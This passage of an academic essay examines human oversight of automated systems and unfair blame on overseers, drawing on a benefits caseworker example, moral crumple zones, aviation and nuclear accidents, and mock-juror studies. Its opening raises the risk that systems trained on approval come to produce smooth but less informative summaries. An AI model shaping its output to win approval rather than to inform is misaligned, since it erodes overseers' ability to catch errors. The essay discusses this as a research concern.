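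Mitchell and colleagues also describe a possible feedback loop. Developers often train systems on human approval, so if tired overseers approve whatever reads smoothly, the next version may produce summaries that are easier to approve and less informative. They present this as a risk and offer no measurements of it. If it did happen, an overseer who missed an error would have relied on a summary that training had made more likely to win her approval.

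### Where human review works

Human review catches errors in some settings. The radiologists in the American experiment rejected about 70 per cent of GPT-4's wrong diagnoses when they saw them alone or with step-by-step reasoning, though some radiologists will have replaced one wrong diagnosis with another.

In the trial *A large language model for complex cardiology care*, general cardiologists worked with an AI assistant called AMIE. They reported clinically significant hallucinations, or invented details, in 6.5 per cent of its responses. The cardiologists identified most of the hallucinations, and working together led to fewer errors overall. The 6.5 per cent may be an underestimate, since it counts only what the cardiologists reported.

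The cardiologists often described these hallucinations as mild. For example, AMIE assumed a patient's sex or mentioned a feature of a heart scan that was not in the scan report. A doctor can catch such mistakes by comparing the response with the patient's records. The errors planted in the Pakistani trial may have been harder to spot, because the researchers chose clinically significant ones and the physicians had to work out the right diagnosis.

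This suggests that review works best when the overseer knows the subject and can check the output against evidence from outside the system. The caseworker's task could meet both conditions. Spotting another person's name on a wage record is much easier than diagnosing a rare disease, provided she has the record on her screen and time to read it.

The overseer may also do better if she records her own decision before she sees the machine's. Mitchell and colleagues recommend this so that the machine's answer doesn't influence hers. However, it loses much of the time the system was meant to save. Bainbridge mentions a study in which people did worse with a computer's help, because they made the decisions anyway and checking the computer was extra work. The method is therefore more practical for a few serious decisions than for hundreds of routine ones.

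### "You should have caught it"

Suppose that the caseworker reviews 500 outputs a day, of which 1 per cent are wrong. She catches 60 per cent of the errors, and she wrongly rejects 5 per cent of the good outputs. On an average day, her decisions look like this:

| | Wrong outputs | Good outputs | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| She rejects | 3 | 24.75 | 27.75 |
| She approves | 2 | 470.25 | 472.25 |
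| Total | 5 | 495 | 500 |

Her review is useful because it cuts the number of errors that take effect from five a day to two. But only 3 of her 27.75 rejections, or about 11 per cent, are right. She judges good outputs much more accurately than bad ones, but there are 99 good outputs for every bad one, so even a low error rate on the good ones produces more wrong rejections than right ones.

If her manager reviews her rejections, he will find that about nine in ten were mistaken. He may tell her to trust the system more, and she may reasonably agree. If she then rejects fewer outputs, she will probably miss more errors too. A more accurate system makes this problem worse, because if only 1 output in 1,000 were wrong and she reviewed them just as well, about 1 per cent of her rejections would be right.

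Suppose one of the day's two missed errors stops a claimant's payment. An investigator who already knows the score was wrong opens the file and within a minute finds another person's name on the wage record. He tells the caseworker she should have caught it. But she had reviewed the file among 499 others, and nothing set it apart. In an eight-hour day without breaks, she had less than 58 seconds for each.

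The investigator may be right that anyone could have caught this error, but if he says the same about every error, he is asking her to catch all of them. If she has a 60 per cent chance of catching each one independently, her chance of catching all five in a day is 0.6<sup>5</sup>, or about 8 per cent. An office that blames her for every miss would therefore have grounds to blame her nearly every day, although she was doing as well as it could have expected. Even if she caught 90 per cent of errors, she would miss at least one on about four days in ten.

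An overseer is to blame for missing an error only if she should and could have noticed it, as the knowledge condition requires. According to Gaube and colleagues, how well oversight detects errors depends on how detectable they are, how able the overseer is to identify them, and what she can do about them. A fair investigator would therefore consider the conditions she worked under at the time, rather than how obvious the error looks now.

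The office could also test whether the error was easy to catch by putting the same file, unmarked, into the queues of ten other trained caseworkers with the same workload. If nine of them rejected the score, it would be reasonable to ask why she didn't. If only four did, her miss would be no evidence of carelessness. Even nine rejections wouldn't prove anything on their own, because a careful person sometimes misses what most people notice. A record showing that she never opened the file would make the case that she was careless much stronger.

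Judging her on many errors rather than one would be fairer still. At five errors a day, she would see about 100 in 20 working days. If her colleagues caught 60 of them and she caught 20, something would be wrong, though it might be her training rather than her effort. The office can't calculate these figures from complaints alone, because some errors go undiscovered. It would have to plant known errors, as Mitchell and colleagues propose, or have someone carefully recheck a random sample of her approvals.

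Planted errors have drawbacks. Bainbridge warned that if a computer is made to fail more often, operators will stop trusting it, and a caseworker who expects planted errors may reject more good outputs. Mitchell and colleagues add that employers could use the results to monitor and punish staff. Rechecking a sample of approvals requires no planted errors but takes more work. If 2 in every 472 approvals are wrong, the office would have to recheck about 236 to find one missed error.

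## How blame falls on the nearest human

After a payment is wrongly stopped, the caseworker's name is on the approval, while the programmers who wrote the code that wrongly matched wages to files may have worked for another company and left years ago. Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, studied how people assign blame in such cases and used the term *moral crumple zone* for a person who is blamed for an automated system's failure despite having had only limited control over it. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In Elish's comparison, the operator absorbs the blame, which protects the technology's reputation for working.

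Elish means more by "moral crumple zone" than scapegoating. Scapegoating usually requires someone who wants to shift the blame, but a moral crumple zone can form by accident, because of how a system divides control and how people report its failures. If the benefits office knows about the matching fault and blames the caseworker to hide it, she is a scapegoat. But if nobody there knows about the fault, and the office's incident form lists "caseworker error" as a possible cause but not "wrong data", the caseworker still takes the blame even though the manager fills in the form honestly.

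### Three Mile Island

Elish's earliest case is the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania on 28 March 1979. Two maintenance workers trying to clear a clogged pipe accidentally stopped the flow of water that carried heat away from the reactor's cooling circuit. The reactor shut itself down, as designed, and a relief valve opened to release pressure. The valve then jammed open, and cooling water drained out. Other pipes should have brought in more, but a worker had left the valves on those pipes closed after a test two days earlier, and nobody in the control room noticed.

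No instrument showed the operators the coolant level directly, so they had to infer it from an auxiliary tank, which stayed full while the reactor was losing water. They concluded that the reactor had too much water and shut off the emergency pumps, which had started automatically. The reactor went without adequate cooling for more than 16 hours, and over a third of the core melted.

Less than two weeks later, the *Los Angeles Times* ran the front-page headline "Nuclear Accident Blamed Primarily on Human Error". An Associated Press story began with the operators' mistakes and mentioned only at the end that the plant's design made it hard to tell what was going on. The presidential commission that investigated the accident found systemic problems and recommended better control rooms. But it stated early in its report that the equipment was good enough to have kept the accident minor if people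 had not failed.

That is probably true, because the pumps would have kept the core covered if the operators had left them alone. But the plant's managers also made mistakes. They had known for weeks that the pipe kept clogging and had chosen not to shut the reactor down, and they had told workers to cut corners when testing valves to save time and money. Elish observes that "human error" generally refers to the operator's error and not the designer's, and here it didn't refer to the managers' either. The operators controlled the pumps but lacked the knowledge to do it well, and other people had decided what their instruments would show.

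### Air France 447

In June 2009, Air France flight 447 from Rio de Janeiro to Paris crashed into the Atlantic, killing all 228 people on board. In normal flight, the Airbus's computers override any command that would make it stall, which happens when the wings meet the air at too steep an angle and lose lift. That night, ice crystals blocked the sensors that measure airspeed. The autopilot disconnected, and the aircraft switched to a mode without this protection.

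One of the two junior pilots in the cockpit pulled back on his stick, which raised the nose. The wings should have met the air at an angle of about 3 degrees, and they would stall at 10. A little over a minute after the switch, the angle had reached 23 degrees. Neither pilot could feel through the stick what the other was doing, and at one point one was pushing forward while the other pulled back.

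To recover from a stall, a pilot has to lower the nose. But the angle of attack eventually reached 41 degrees, so extreme that the computer treated the reading as invalid and stopped announcing a stall. Lowering the nose, the correct response, made the reading valid again and brought the warning back, while raising it made the warning stop. The aircraft hit the water four minutes and 20 seconds after the sensors froze.

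Elish accepts that the pilots should at first have had enough knowledge and time to recover, so they had a weaker excuse than the operators at Three Mile Island. Their excuse became stronger once the warning began to mislead them. The two junior pilots had also spent most of their flying hours in Airbuses, where a pilot mainly monitors the systems, and had little practice flying by hand.

The French investigators listed the system's feedback and the pilots' training among the causes, along with the crew's responses, but American news coverage focused on the crew. CNN's story mentioned only in its second half that Airbus already knew about the icing problem and had begun replacing the sensors, though not yet on this aircraft. Elish contrasts this with a 1986 newspaper article about an earlier Airbus, in which an aviation expert promised that the computers would protect passengers from "any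 dumb moves by the pilot". People regard the automation as safer than the pilot, yet expect the pilot to do better than the automation when it fails.

### How certification leaves only the pilot to blame

Elish argues that regulators add to the problem by certifying the autopilot as software, separately from the person who will use it. The autopilot counts as working correctly if it gives the pilot a specified amount of time to take over when it can't continue. No certificate covers the pilot and the autopilot together, so nobody has to show that a startled pilot can work out what is happening in that time. If the autopilot disconnects as specified and the aircraft then crashes, the pilot is the only part of the system that can have failed.

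This describes certification better than it describes accident investigation, since the French investigators looked at how the crew and the aircraft worked together. But a certificate can mislead anyone who takes it as proof that the system was not at fault. The benefits office could make the same mistake if the supplier had certified that the software calculates scores correctly from the data it receives, and the office had certified that its caseworkers were trained. The score of 91 was correct for the wages in the file. If nobody has tested whether a trained caseworker using that screen notices when wages belong to someone else, the office's records will show a working system and an employee who made a mistake.

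Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026), in *Unsafe at any AUC*, apply to AI a similar idea from safety engineering, that accidents can happen even when every component meets its specification, because the danger lies in how the components interact. They complain that common AI safety measures, such as monitoring a system after release, leave front-line developers and users responsible for safety. They also recommend assuming that a system's operators acted in good faith on the information they had. This is a sensible starting assumption for an investigation, but it shouldn't decide the result, because some operators are careless.

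### Therac-25, where the manufacturer took the blame

Operators don't always become moral crumple zones. In the mid-1980s, the Therac-25, a computerised radiation therapy machine, gave patients massive overdoses in six known accidents. If a technician quickly typed an incorrect series of commands, the machine delivered a dose but displayed an error indicating that it had not, and the technician then gave another. Lawsuits against the manufacturer followed, and the *New York Times* attributed the overdoses to a "Computer Mistake" in a headline.

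Elish compares the three cases to work out when to expect a moral crumple zone. One condition is heavy publicity immediately after an accident, when reporters need an explanation and investigators don't have one yet. By the time the public heard about the Therac-25, months of inquiries had already traced the fault to the manufacturer. Another condition is that the operators knew something was wrong and responded badly, as the operators at Three Mile Island and the Air France pilots did. The Therac-25 technicians had no sign of a malfunction except patients' reports of pain. Finally, automation is easier to regard as faultless when it largely does what its designers intended, as it did in the other two cases but not in the Therac-25.

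Three accidents are not enough to establish these conditions, and the accidents differ in many other ways. According to Kroll and colleagues, overconfidence in the Therac-25's design led people to ignore or discount incidents. If hospitals and regulators had not taken so long to suspect the machine, they might have prevented some of the later overdoses.

A wrongly stopped benefit payment meets few of Elish's conditions, because it attracts no publicity and sets off no alarm on the caseworker's screen. But it leaves a record of her approval, and some designs create such a record from very little human input. In 2015 Tesla proposed that a car driving itself would change lanes only after the driver approved by clicking the turn signal. The click would make changing lanes the driver's decision, even if the driver had hardly looked.

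Elish studied blame in the press and among the American public, not legal liability. She suspects that public blame affects the law through media accounts and official accident reports, and that people who believe they were at fault may not use their legal rights. In the Uber case, Tempe's police chief told a reporter within days of the crash that the company would probably not be at fault. This fits her suspicion but doesn't show that early opinions influenced the prosecutors, who had far more evidence by the time they charged the driver.

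### The clinician as a liability sink

In medicine, public blame and legal liability are more likely to fall on the same person. Lawton, Morgan and colleagues warn in *Clinicians risk becoming ‘liability sinks’ for artificial intelligence* (2024) that clinicians may unfairly be held liable for harm they had limited control over. Porter and colleagues, who include some of the same researchers, explain that the nearest human is often the easiest person to sue. Hospitals also rely on the clinician as a final safeguard, after other people have designed, bought and installed the system. If she follows a wrong recommendation from the system, she risks bearing all of the liability even though the system was at fault.

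A patient's lawyer can ask a clinician why she followed an AI system's wrong recommendation instead of using her own judgement, or why she ignored a correct one. A clinician who gets a second opinion from a colleague faces a similar choice, and the law requires only that she choose reasonably. But with an AI system, she may not be able to ask for the reasons behind the opinion, and the court will already know which choice was right.

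Clinicians worry about being blamed both for following an AI recommendation and for ignoring one. Of the 20 health professionals interviewed for *Perspectives of Health Care Professionals on the Use of AI*, three were concerned about the legal consequences of not following an AI recommendation. A psychiatrist quoted in *Physician Perspectives on the Potential Benefits and Risks of Applying Artificial Intelligence* expected the doctor to be at fault for trusting the machine if a patient then died by suicide. *Toward a human-centered digital ecosystem*, an article about systems that monitor hospital infections, warns that a clinician risks liability if she follows an unusual recommendation and the patient is harmed. That risk encourages her to use the system only to confirm what she already planned, so she would not benefit when it noticed something she had missed.

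### What mock jurors think of radiologists

Several experiments have tested how potential jurors would judge such a clinician. In *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?*, a representative sample of 2,000 US adults judged physicians less liable if they had provided standard care, and also if they had accepted the AI's advice, even when it recommended non-standard care. This suggests that jurors may be kinder than lawyers expect to a doctor who follows unusual advice, although a real jury would also hear expert witnesses describe what a competent doctor would have done.

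Rejecting correct advice seems to be more dangerous. In a study described in Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025), more than 1,300 participants read about a radiologist who had missed an abnormality on a scan. The abnormality was either a brain bleed or lung cancer, according to AZmed's *AI radiology reduces errors and transparency reduces lawsuits*, a blog post by a company that sells such software. The researchers randomly varied whether the radiologist had used an AI system and whether its result agreed with the radiologist's. When the AI had found what the radiologist missed, 72.9 per cent of participants judged against the radiologist. For the same case without AI, the figure was 56.3 per cent, as reported in AuntMinnie's *Can AI reduce malpractice risk for radiologists?*

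The radiologist gained little protection if the AI had also missed the abnormality, according to the podcast Code & Cure. For a radiologist who misses something, using AI could therefore make some lawsuits harder to defend and none much easier. But the AI may also keep her from missing it.

Participants judged the radiologist less harshly when the researchers told them how often the AI was wrong. This makes sense because if, for example, 60 of every 100 scans the AI flags are normal, a radiologist who rejects a flag will usually be right. A juror who doesn't know this hears only about the one flag in the case, which was correct.

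A later study by the same group tested whether the order of work matters. The 282 participants considered a case in which a radiologist found no bleeding in a patient's brain although the AI had flagged the scan. In one version, the radiologist saw the AI's result first and read the scan once. In the other, the radiologist read the scan both before and after seeing the AI's result. AuntMinnie reports that 74.7 per cent sided with the patient when the radiologist had read the scan once, compared with 52.9 per cent when the radiologist had read it twice.

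Jurors probably saw the second reading as evidence of care. AuntMinnie's explanation, that they were punishing doctors who seemed to rubber-stamp the AI's finding, can't be right, because the radiologist rejected the finding in both versions. The second reading may well have shown care, but a hospital could also require two readings on paper without giving radiologists time to do either properly, and a juror might not be able to tell.

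In these experiments, people decided alone after reading a short summary, whereas real jurors hear evidence from both sides and discuss it. The radiologist in the experiments was also always wrong. That is realistic for a lawsuit, but a radiologist deciding whether to reject a flag doesn't yet know whether it is correct. If she has read this research, she knows that accepting the flag and ordering more tests is legally safer. Some of those tests will be unnecessary, and a hospital that wanted its radiologists to check the AI independently will have given them a reason to defer to it.

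### Drivers and their automated cars

Avery (2022), in *Fumble! Anti-Human Bias in the Wake of Socio-Technical System Failures*, calls Elish's evidence anecdotal. The criticism is fair, because Elish chose famous accidents in which the operators had made real mistakes. To find out whether people blame an operator more because a machine was involved, researchers have to keep the mistake the same and change who made it.

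*Drivers are blamed more than their automated cars when both make mistakes* (Awad, Levine and colleagues, 2020) reports five studies in which participants read about a car that killed a pedestrian. In most versions, the car had a main driver and a second driver who monitored the first and could step in. Either could be a human or a machine. Participants rated on a 100-point scale how blameworthy each driver was and how far each had caused the death.

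In some stories, only one driver made a mistake. The main driver was steering safely past the pedestrian when the second driver took over and hit the pedestrian. Participants blamed the second driver far more, and whether that driver was a human or a machine made no reliable difference.

In other stories, both drivers made a mistake, as the main driver was heading for the pedestrian and the second driver failed to step in. In these cases, participants rated the human about 17 points higher than the machine in each of the first two studies, which together included more than 1,500 people. The table shows the average ratings for the machine (or, in some versions, the company that made the car) when every driver had made a mistake.

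| Who was driving and monitoring | First study | Second study |
|---|---|---|
| Machine driving, nobody monitoring | – | 75.6 |
| Machine driving, machine monitoring | 68.0 | – |
| Machine driving, human monitoring | 57.2 | 59.5 |
| Human driving, machine monitoring | 53.4 | 48.5 |

In the second study, adding a human monitor reduced the machine's rating by about 16 points, although the machine had made the same mistake. One possible reason is that two drivers share the blame that one would have taken alone. The first study was partly designed to test this. It compared a human monitor with a machine monitor, and the rating was still about 11 points lower with the human. But participants may have thought of two machines in one car as a single system, so the comparison doesn't completely rule out shared blame as the explanation.

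Having the last chance to prevent the death didn't consistently attract more blame. In the second study, participants rated the monitor almost 7 points lower for blame than the main driver. This doesn't fit well with the idea that blame falls on whoever is nearest to the harm. It seems to have mattered more that one of the drivers was human.

The gap in blame between human and machine was smaller in the later studies. It was about 11 points out of 100 when 375 participants read realistic newspaper articles about the crash, and only 2.6 points when a nationally representative sample of 2,000 Americans read the same kind of articles. The 2.6-point gap was still statistically significant, and it went in the same direction in 33 of 40 demographic groups. But it was small, and the best sample produced the smallest gap of any study in which both drivers made a mistake.

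Awad and colleagues expect juries to go too easy on car manufacturers when the driver and the car are both at fault. Their early results support this more strongly than their last one. They acknowledge that the stories were hypothetical and that it is unclear what people mean when they blame a machine. For example, someone can blame a forest fire for forcing people from their homes without thinking that the fire deserves punishment.

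### Handovers in driving and bail

Avery tested how people assign blame when a machine passes control to a person. In the main driving experiment, 30 US adults read 16 accident reports. In each, an AI driver told the human to take over, and a crash followed. Avery varied how much recent practice the driver had, how difficult the situation was, and whether the crash came within moments or after half an hour or more. Participants rated who was at fault on a scale from 0 (definitely the human) to 100 (definitely the AI), where 50 meant both equally.

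The average answer was 12.5. It was nearly the same when another 30 people compared the driver with the AI's developers, and 15.4 when another 30 compared the driver with the company that made it. Avery calls this "fumble bias". In a version with 35 people, answers did not differ measurably between questions about fault, blame, cause and legal liability, but with so few people, a real difference could easily have gone undetected.

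This is a bias, however, only if the scores were wrong. A driver who has held the wheel for half an hour before crashing is probably at fault, so a low score is correct in that case. The stronger evidence of bias is that the average was below 28 for all 16 accidents, including those in which the driver had very little time. Only 30 people took part in each of these versions, but the effect was large enough to make the small sample a minor problem.

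Avery's bail experiment had a better comparison. It told 130 people about a judge who set bail for a young Black man charged with assault and battery, on the recommendation of an expert adviser. Half the participants were told the adviser was an AI, and the other half that it was a human. In both versions, the judge had to review every case but rarely departed from the adviser's recommendations. The adviser recommended bail of $40,000, although $5,000 would arguably have been more usual, and the judge agreed. The man couldn't pay and spent a long time in jail before the charges were dropped, and researchers later concluded that racial bias might explain the decision.

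The average score was 37.6 when the adviser was an AI, which put more of the fault on the judge, and 46.8 when the adviser was human, which was not significantly different from an equal split. The judge did the same thing in both cases, so at least some of the extra fault came from replacing the human adviser with a machine. Participants also rated the AI much lower than either person for moral capacity, and parties rated higher received more of the fault. Avery suggests that people hesitate to say a machine caused harm because they don't think it can do wrong.

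A single scale can't show whether participants thought worse of the judge or merely found the AI harder to blame. If the judge is to blame to the same degree in both versions, she is wronged when the AI's share is added to hers, but not when part of that share goes to nobody.

In a follow-up with about 80 people, Avery told half about research on how badly people perform after a handover. That half scored 49.4 on average, compared with 38.3 for the others. This suggests that a judge or lawyer could reduce the effect by explaining the research to jurors. But Avery told the informed group clearly that handovers set people up to fail, so some of them may have given the answer this implied.

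### A nurse in, on and out of the loop

*In the loop, out of sync*, an anonymised abstract for a 2026 conference in Utrecht, describes two experiments about a hospital system that decides how urgently patients need care. The system wrongly gives a patient low priority, and the patient dies. Participants rated the moral responsibility of the system, a nurse who operated it, the IT staff who designed it and the hospital board that commissioned it.

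In the first experiment, 260 people read a version in which the nurse was in the loop (she had to approve each decision), on the loop (she only had to intervene when necessary) or out of the loop. They held her about equally responsible in the first two cases, and their ratings of her changed greatly only when she was out of the loop. Their ratings of the system stayed about the same in all three.

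Participants seem not to have taken into account that the nurse's job is harder on the loop. If a hospital moved its nurses from approving decisions to monitoring them, errors would therefore be harder to catch, but the public might not blame the nurses any less.

The second experiment, with 520 people, also varied whether the hospital had meaningful human control over the system. This meant that the system responded to the reasons people would consider decisive, and that at least one person understood its abilities and limits. When the hospital lacked this control, ratings changed for the IT staff and the board but not for the nurse. The abstract's interpretation is that blame moves up the organisation when the design is poor, but the nurse's closeness to the decision still matters as much.

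The abstract describes the effects on the IT staff and the board as pronounced, but whether the hospital had control explained only about 2 to 3 per cent of the variation in their ratings. The results also come from a single medical story. Still, the result for the nurse is worrying. If someone else has designed a system badly, the nurse will often know less about when it is wrong, so she should often bear less responsibility.

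### Why the experiments disagree

*Who's to Blame?* (Meier, Wylie and Laham, 2025) reports three studies with 628 participants that found no special tendency to blame humans. Participants judged stories about driving, medicine and the military in which a human and a machine each acted independently. They blamed whichever one had broken a norm, such as a rule of safe driving, and blamed humans and machines about equally for doing so. In the third study, the more they blamed one, the less they blamed the other.

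This agrees with Awad and colleagues' result for crashes in which only one driver made a mistake. The results differ when the human and the machine are both at fault. Supervision could explain the difference, because one driver had to correct the other in Awad and colleagues' study, while neither was in charge of the other in Meier and colleagues' stories. A supervisor who misses a mistake breaks an additional norm, and people may blame her for that.

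But supervision can't be the whole explanation, because Awad's participants also blamed the human more when the machine was the supervisor. Avery's results suggest that people may blame whichever of the two broke a norm if only one did, and the one they think capable of doing wrong if both did. The size of the studies may also matter. With 628 people, Meier and colleagues would probably have noticed a gap of 17 points, but they could easily have missed one of 2.6.

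Findings also conflict on whether a human overseer reduces the blame placed on the machine. Awad's participants blamed the machine less when a human was involved, but in the Utrecht experiment the machine's rating was the same whether the nurse was in, on or out of the loop. This may be because the studies differed in whom participants could blame. Awad and colleagues combined ratings of the car and its manufacturer, while the Utrecht participants could blame the designers and the board separately. Utrecht participants who thought an overseer excused the organisation could therefore blame the designers and the board less without changing their rating of the machine.

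It is similarly unclear whether blaming an organisation more means blaming the overseer less. Meier and colleagues found such a trade-off between a human and a machine, and Avery's scale forced participants to make one. The Utrecht participants rated each party separately, and the nurse's rating didn't change when the board's did. They may have thought both had done something wrong, so blaming one was no reason to excuse the other. If people usually think this way, an investigation that exposes the benefits office's faulty software will damage the office's reputation without doing much to improve the caseworker's.

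These experiments are weaker evidence of how people blame overseers who had no real chance to prevent the harm. In Awad's stories, the human monitor could always have swerved. Avery varied how much time the driver had, and participants still put most of the fault on drivers who had only moments. Researchers could test this more directly by giving the nurse a button that doesn't work, or a screen without the patient's symptoms, and measuring whether people blame her less.

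## When holding the human responsible is unfair

Participants in several of these experiments put much of the blame on the human, which can be fair. A nurse who sees alarming symptoms and still approves a low priority deserves blame, whatever the machine recommended. But blaming an overseer who could not have done better is unfair, and some organisations meet a human-in-the-loop requirement in a way that leaves their overseers in that position.

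### The unfairness argument

The argument runs as follows:

1. A person is to blame for a harm only if she could have affected it, and knew, or should and could have known, what was at stake.
2. Some organisations meet a human-in-the-loop requirement by appointing an overseer who can't change the outcome or can't tell when the output is wrong.
3. Unless she brought this on herself through some earlier fault, she is not to blame when a wrong output does harm.
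4. Her employer, a court or the public blames her anyway, because she approved the output.
5. Any careful person in her job would have approved it too.
6. The requirement, applied in this way, therefore assigns blame that nobody in the job could have avoided, which is unfair.

The first premise is close to the old principle of criminal law that a court may punish only people who are to blame, and that only people at fault are to blame. *Faultless Guilt* (2016) says that perhaps no principle is more canonical, but goes on to propose a rival account that bases criminal liability on relationships. Even on such an account, someone would have to explain which relationship justifies punishing the caseworker, who did not build the system, choose it or profit from it.

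She isn't responsible for the stopped payment just because her approval was the last step before it. In *No-Fault Responsibility for Outcomes*, Adams (2014) accepts that people can be responsible for bad outcomes without being at fault. But he argues that causing an outcome is not the same as being responsible for it, and that causation isn't necessarily the most decisive factor in responsibility.

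The argument is weaker as a criticism of the legal rules, because most of them place duties on organisations rather than on the overseer. An office could require its caseworkers to approve decisions, give them no means of checking those decisions, and never blame them. Its oversight would be useless, but it would not treat the caseworkers unfairly in this way. The unfairness arises when the office doesn't give caseworkers what they need to do the job and someone still blames them for doing it badly.

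### Undeserved blame, shifted costs and distress

Blaming such an overseer can wrong her in more than one way, most obviously because she doesn't deserve it. Blame implies that she was careless or didn't care, which is false. If the office paid her €100 each time it wrongly blamed her, she would still have a complaint, because the money wouldn't correct what the blame implied about her.

She is also wronged if she bears a loss so that someone else can save money. Suppose the office gives her 40 seconds for each score instead of ten minutes. At the €6 per ten minutes assumed earlier, this saves €5.60 a case, or €56,000 over 10,000 cases. If she then loses her job over a wrong score, she bears the loss while the office keeps the savings. This would be unfair even if nobody blamed her, for example if a statute fined whoever signed a wrongful stop. Insurance could cover the fine, but it wouldn't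 correct any undeserved blame.

She may also suffer distress, whether or not anyone else blames her. Devitt (2022) calls some soldiers who work with AI "cooked apples". Unlike a bad apple, who kills civilians deliberately, a cooked apple means well but has to make decisions in conditions that leave little chance of preventing harm. Other people may blame these soldiers unfairly, or the soldiers may blame themselves. They may also suffer *moral injury*, the psychological effect of feeling ethically compromised by their conduct in war.

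Devitt cites a 2019 air force study in which 6.15 per cent of drone pilots had post-traumatic stress disorder, and other research in which drone crews had more psychiatric symptoms than pilots of conventional aircraft. She also stresses that most drone pilots suffer neither moral injury nor post-traumatic stress. These figures are weak evidence about benefits caseworkers, whose work doesn't involve killing, and they don't separate pilots who could have prevented a harm from those who couldn't.

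People can feel distress without having been wronged. A driver who hits a cyclist while texting ought to feel terrible. The overseer has a complaint if her employer could have spared her the distress by giving her the wage record or by not asking for her approval, but chose not to.

### Four conditions for effective oversight

To apply the argument, we need a way to tell whether a particular overseer could have done better. Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, offer one. They define an effective overseer as someone who meets four conditions:

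- **Causal power.** She can make a relevant difference to the system or its effects. Someone working beside a factory robot may need a stop button, while someone overseeing a tool that ranks university applicants may need only the ability to disregard the ranking. A stop button that doesn't work is a "pseudo-option".
- **Epistemic access.** She knows enough about the system, the risk and what would reduce it. Her knowledge need not be perfect.
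- **Self-control.** She can decide on a course of action and carry it out. She may be unable to do so if she is severely sleep-deprived, or if the job is so dull that any normal person's mind would wander.
- **Fitting intentions.** She wants to reduce the risk. A racist who overrides an admissions system whenever it ranks people of colour highly may have power, knowledge and self-control, but not fitting intentions.

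Sterz and colleagues argue that causal power, epistemic access and self-control are together enough to make a person morally responsible. They sum this up as a formula:

*effectiveness = moral responsibility + fitting intentions*

The formula has a useful consequence for fairness. If an overseer means well but her position makes her ineffective, she must lack causal power, epistemic access or self-control, and so she isn't morally responsible for the harm. An office therefore can't admit that its oversight was ineffective, accept that its caseworker meant well, and still hold her responsible. (One missed error doesn't prove that oversight was ineffective, because effective overseers miss some errors too.)

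A person deserves blame only if they are morally responsible in this sense and have also done something wrong. A caseworker who rightly keeps a payment going is responsible for that decision but doesn't deserve blame for it.

Read literally, the definition of epistemic access requires the overseer to have sufficient knowledge, so a caseworker who never opened the file would lack it and escape responsibility. The definition should instead count what she could have learnt with reasonable effort, in line with the version of the knowledge condition that covers what a person should and could have known. The conditions also come in degrees, and Sterz and colleagues leave open how much of each is enough. Forty seconds may be plenty of time to check a date on a form but not a wage history.

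Employers influence all four conditions, including the overseer's intentions. Sterz and colleagues describe a human resources manager who has to make a hiring system fairer and also invite only the best candidates. These duties conflict if the only way to correct an unfair ranking is to invite people who look less suitable. Porter and colleagues hold that a duty should not conflict with a person's other duties. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) adds that satisfying work could make fitting intentions more likely, although it can't stop someone with bad ones. So when a caseworker seems not to care about errors, it is worth checking whether the office rewards her only for speed.

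### The same approval in three offices

Suppose three caseworkers in three offices each approve the wrong score of 91 from the original example, with the same result for the claimant.

The first caseworker has 40 seconds and sees only the number. The second has enough time, the system's reasons, the whole file and the authority to refuse without penalty. The wage record in her file shows the claimant's name, but the date of birth differs by one digit. She compares the names and amounts and misses the digit. The third has the same time, information and authority, but the wage record in her file shows a completely different name, right next to the claimant's. She notices and approves anyway because she wants to clear her queue before lunch.

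| | Bare score, 40 seconds | Full means, careful check | Full means, contradiction ignored |
|---|---|---|---|
| Causal power | Little: she can refuse, but not selectively | Yes | Yes |
| Epistemic access | No | Yes, though not perfect | Yes |
| Self-control | Yes, unless the pace has exhausted her | Yes | Yes |
| Fitting intentions | Yes | Yes | No |
| Verdict | Not to blame | Responsible, but probably not to blame | To blame |

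The caseworker with the bare score can click "refuse", but she has no way to choose which scores to refuse, so she could have protected this claimant only by guessing or by refusing everyone's score. The careful caseworker could have caught the error, and the claimant can fairly ask her how she missed it. Whether she deserves any blame depends on how many careful people would have spotted one wrong digit.

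The caseworker who ignored the contradiction deserves blame, even though the supplier should have fixed the matching. Sterz and colleagues allow an overseer and a deployer to be responsible for the same risk. If she had approved without looking at the wage record, she would still be to blame, because she could and should have known what was in it, but her fault would be carelessness rather than callousness.

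The score, the harm and the signature are the same in all three offices. An investigator who has only the approval record can't tell which caseworker deserves blame. He would also need to know what was on each caseworker's screen, how long she had to decide, and what happened to colleagues who refused to approve.

Faas and colleagues suggest that an overseer's limited knowledge and influence may matter less if the overseer is there mainly to improve performance. An office could reasonably use quick approvals for that purpose, but then it shouldn't treat them as proof that the caseworker considered each case.

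### Meaningful human control

Sterz and colleagues' conditions apply to one overseer, but a test of the whole arrangement comes from the debate on autonomous weapons. In that debate, the campaign group Article 36 popularised the principle of *meaningful human control*, which holds that humans, not computers, should remain in control of important decisions about lethal force, and so remain morally responsible for them. Many governments and scholars liked the principle, but nobody had explained in detail what made control "meaningful".

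Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018), in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, argue that being in the loop is not enough to give a person control, since her whole job might be to push a button by reflex when a light comes on. Methnani, Aler Tubella and colleagues (2021), in *Let Me Take Over*, agree, and add that a person may control one part of a process but have no influence over other critical parts. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven propose two necessary conditions for meaningful human control, tracking and tracing.

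Tracking requires the system's behaviour to change with the human reasons that matter in the situation. *Meaningful human control* (Cavalcante Siebert, Lupetti and colleagues, 2022) compares this to a thermometer, whose mercury rises and falls with the temperature but stays still if only the humidity changes.

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven use the example of a program that learned to tell photos of wolves from photos of huskies. It gave good results only because most of the wolf photos had snow in the background. It would have labeled a husky in the snow a wolf. To track the right property, the program would have to answer "wolf" if the animal were a wolf, and not otherwise, whatever was in the background.

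The benefits system fails in a similar way. Its score should be high if and only if the claimant is hiding wages, but it would give 91 to anyone whose file contained those wages, even if the wages were someone else's.

A system can meet the tracking condition and still do something terrible. Suppose a commander knows that a weapon can't comply with the laws of war and uses it for an unlawful attack because of the military advantage. She is plainly to blame, and Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven count this as meaningful human control because the weapon does what she wants for her reasons.

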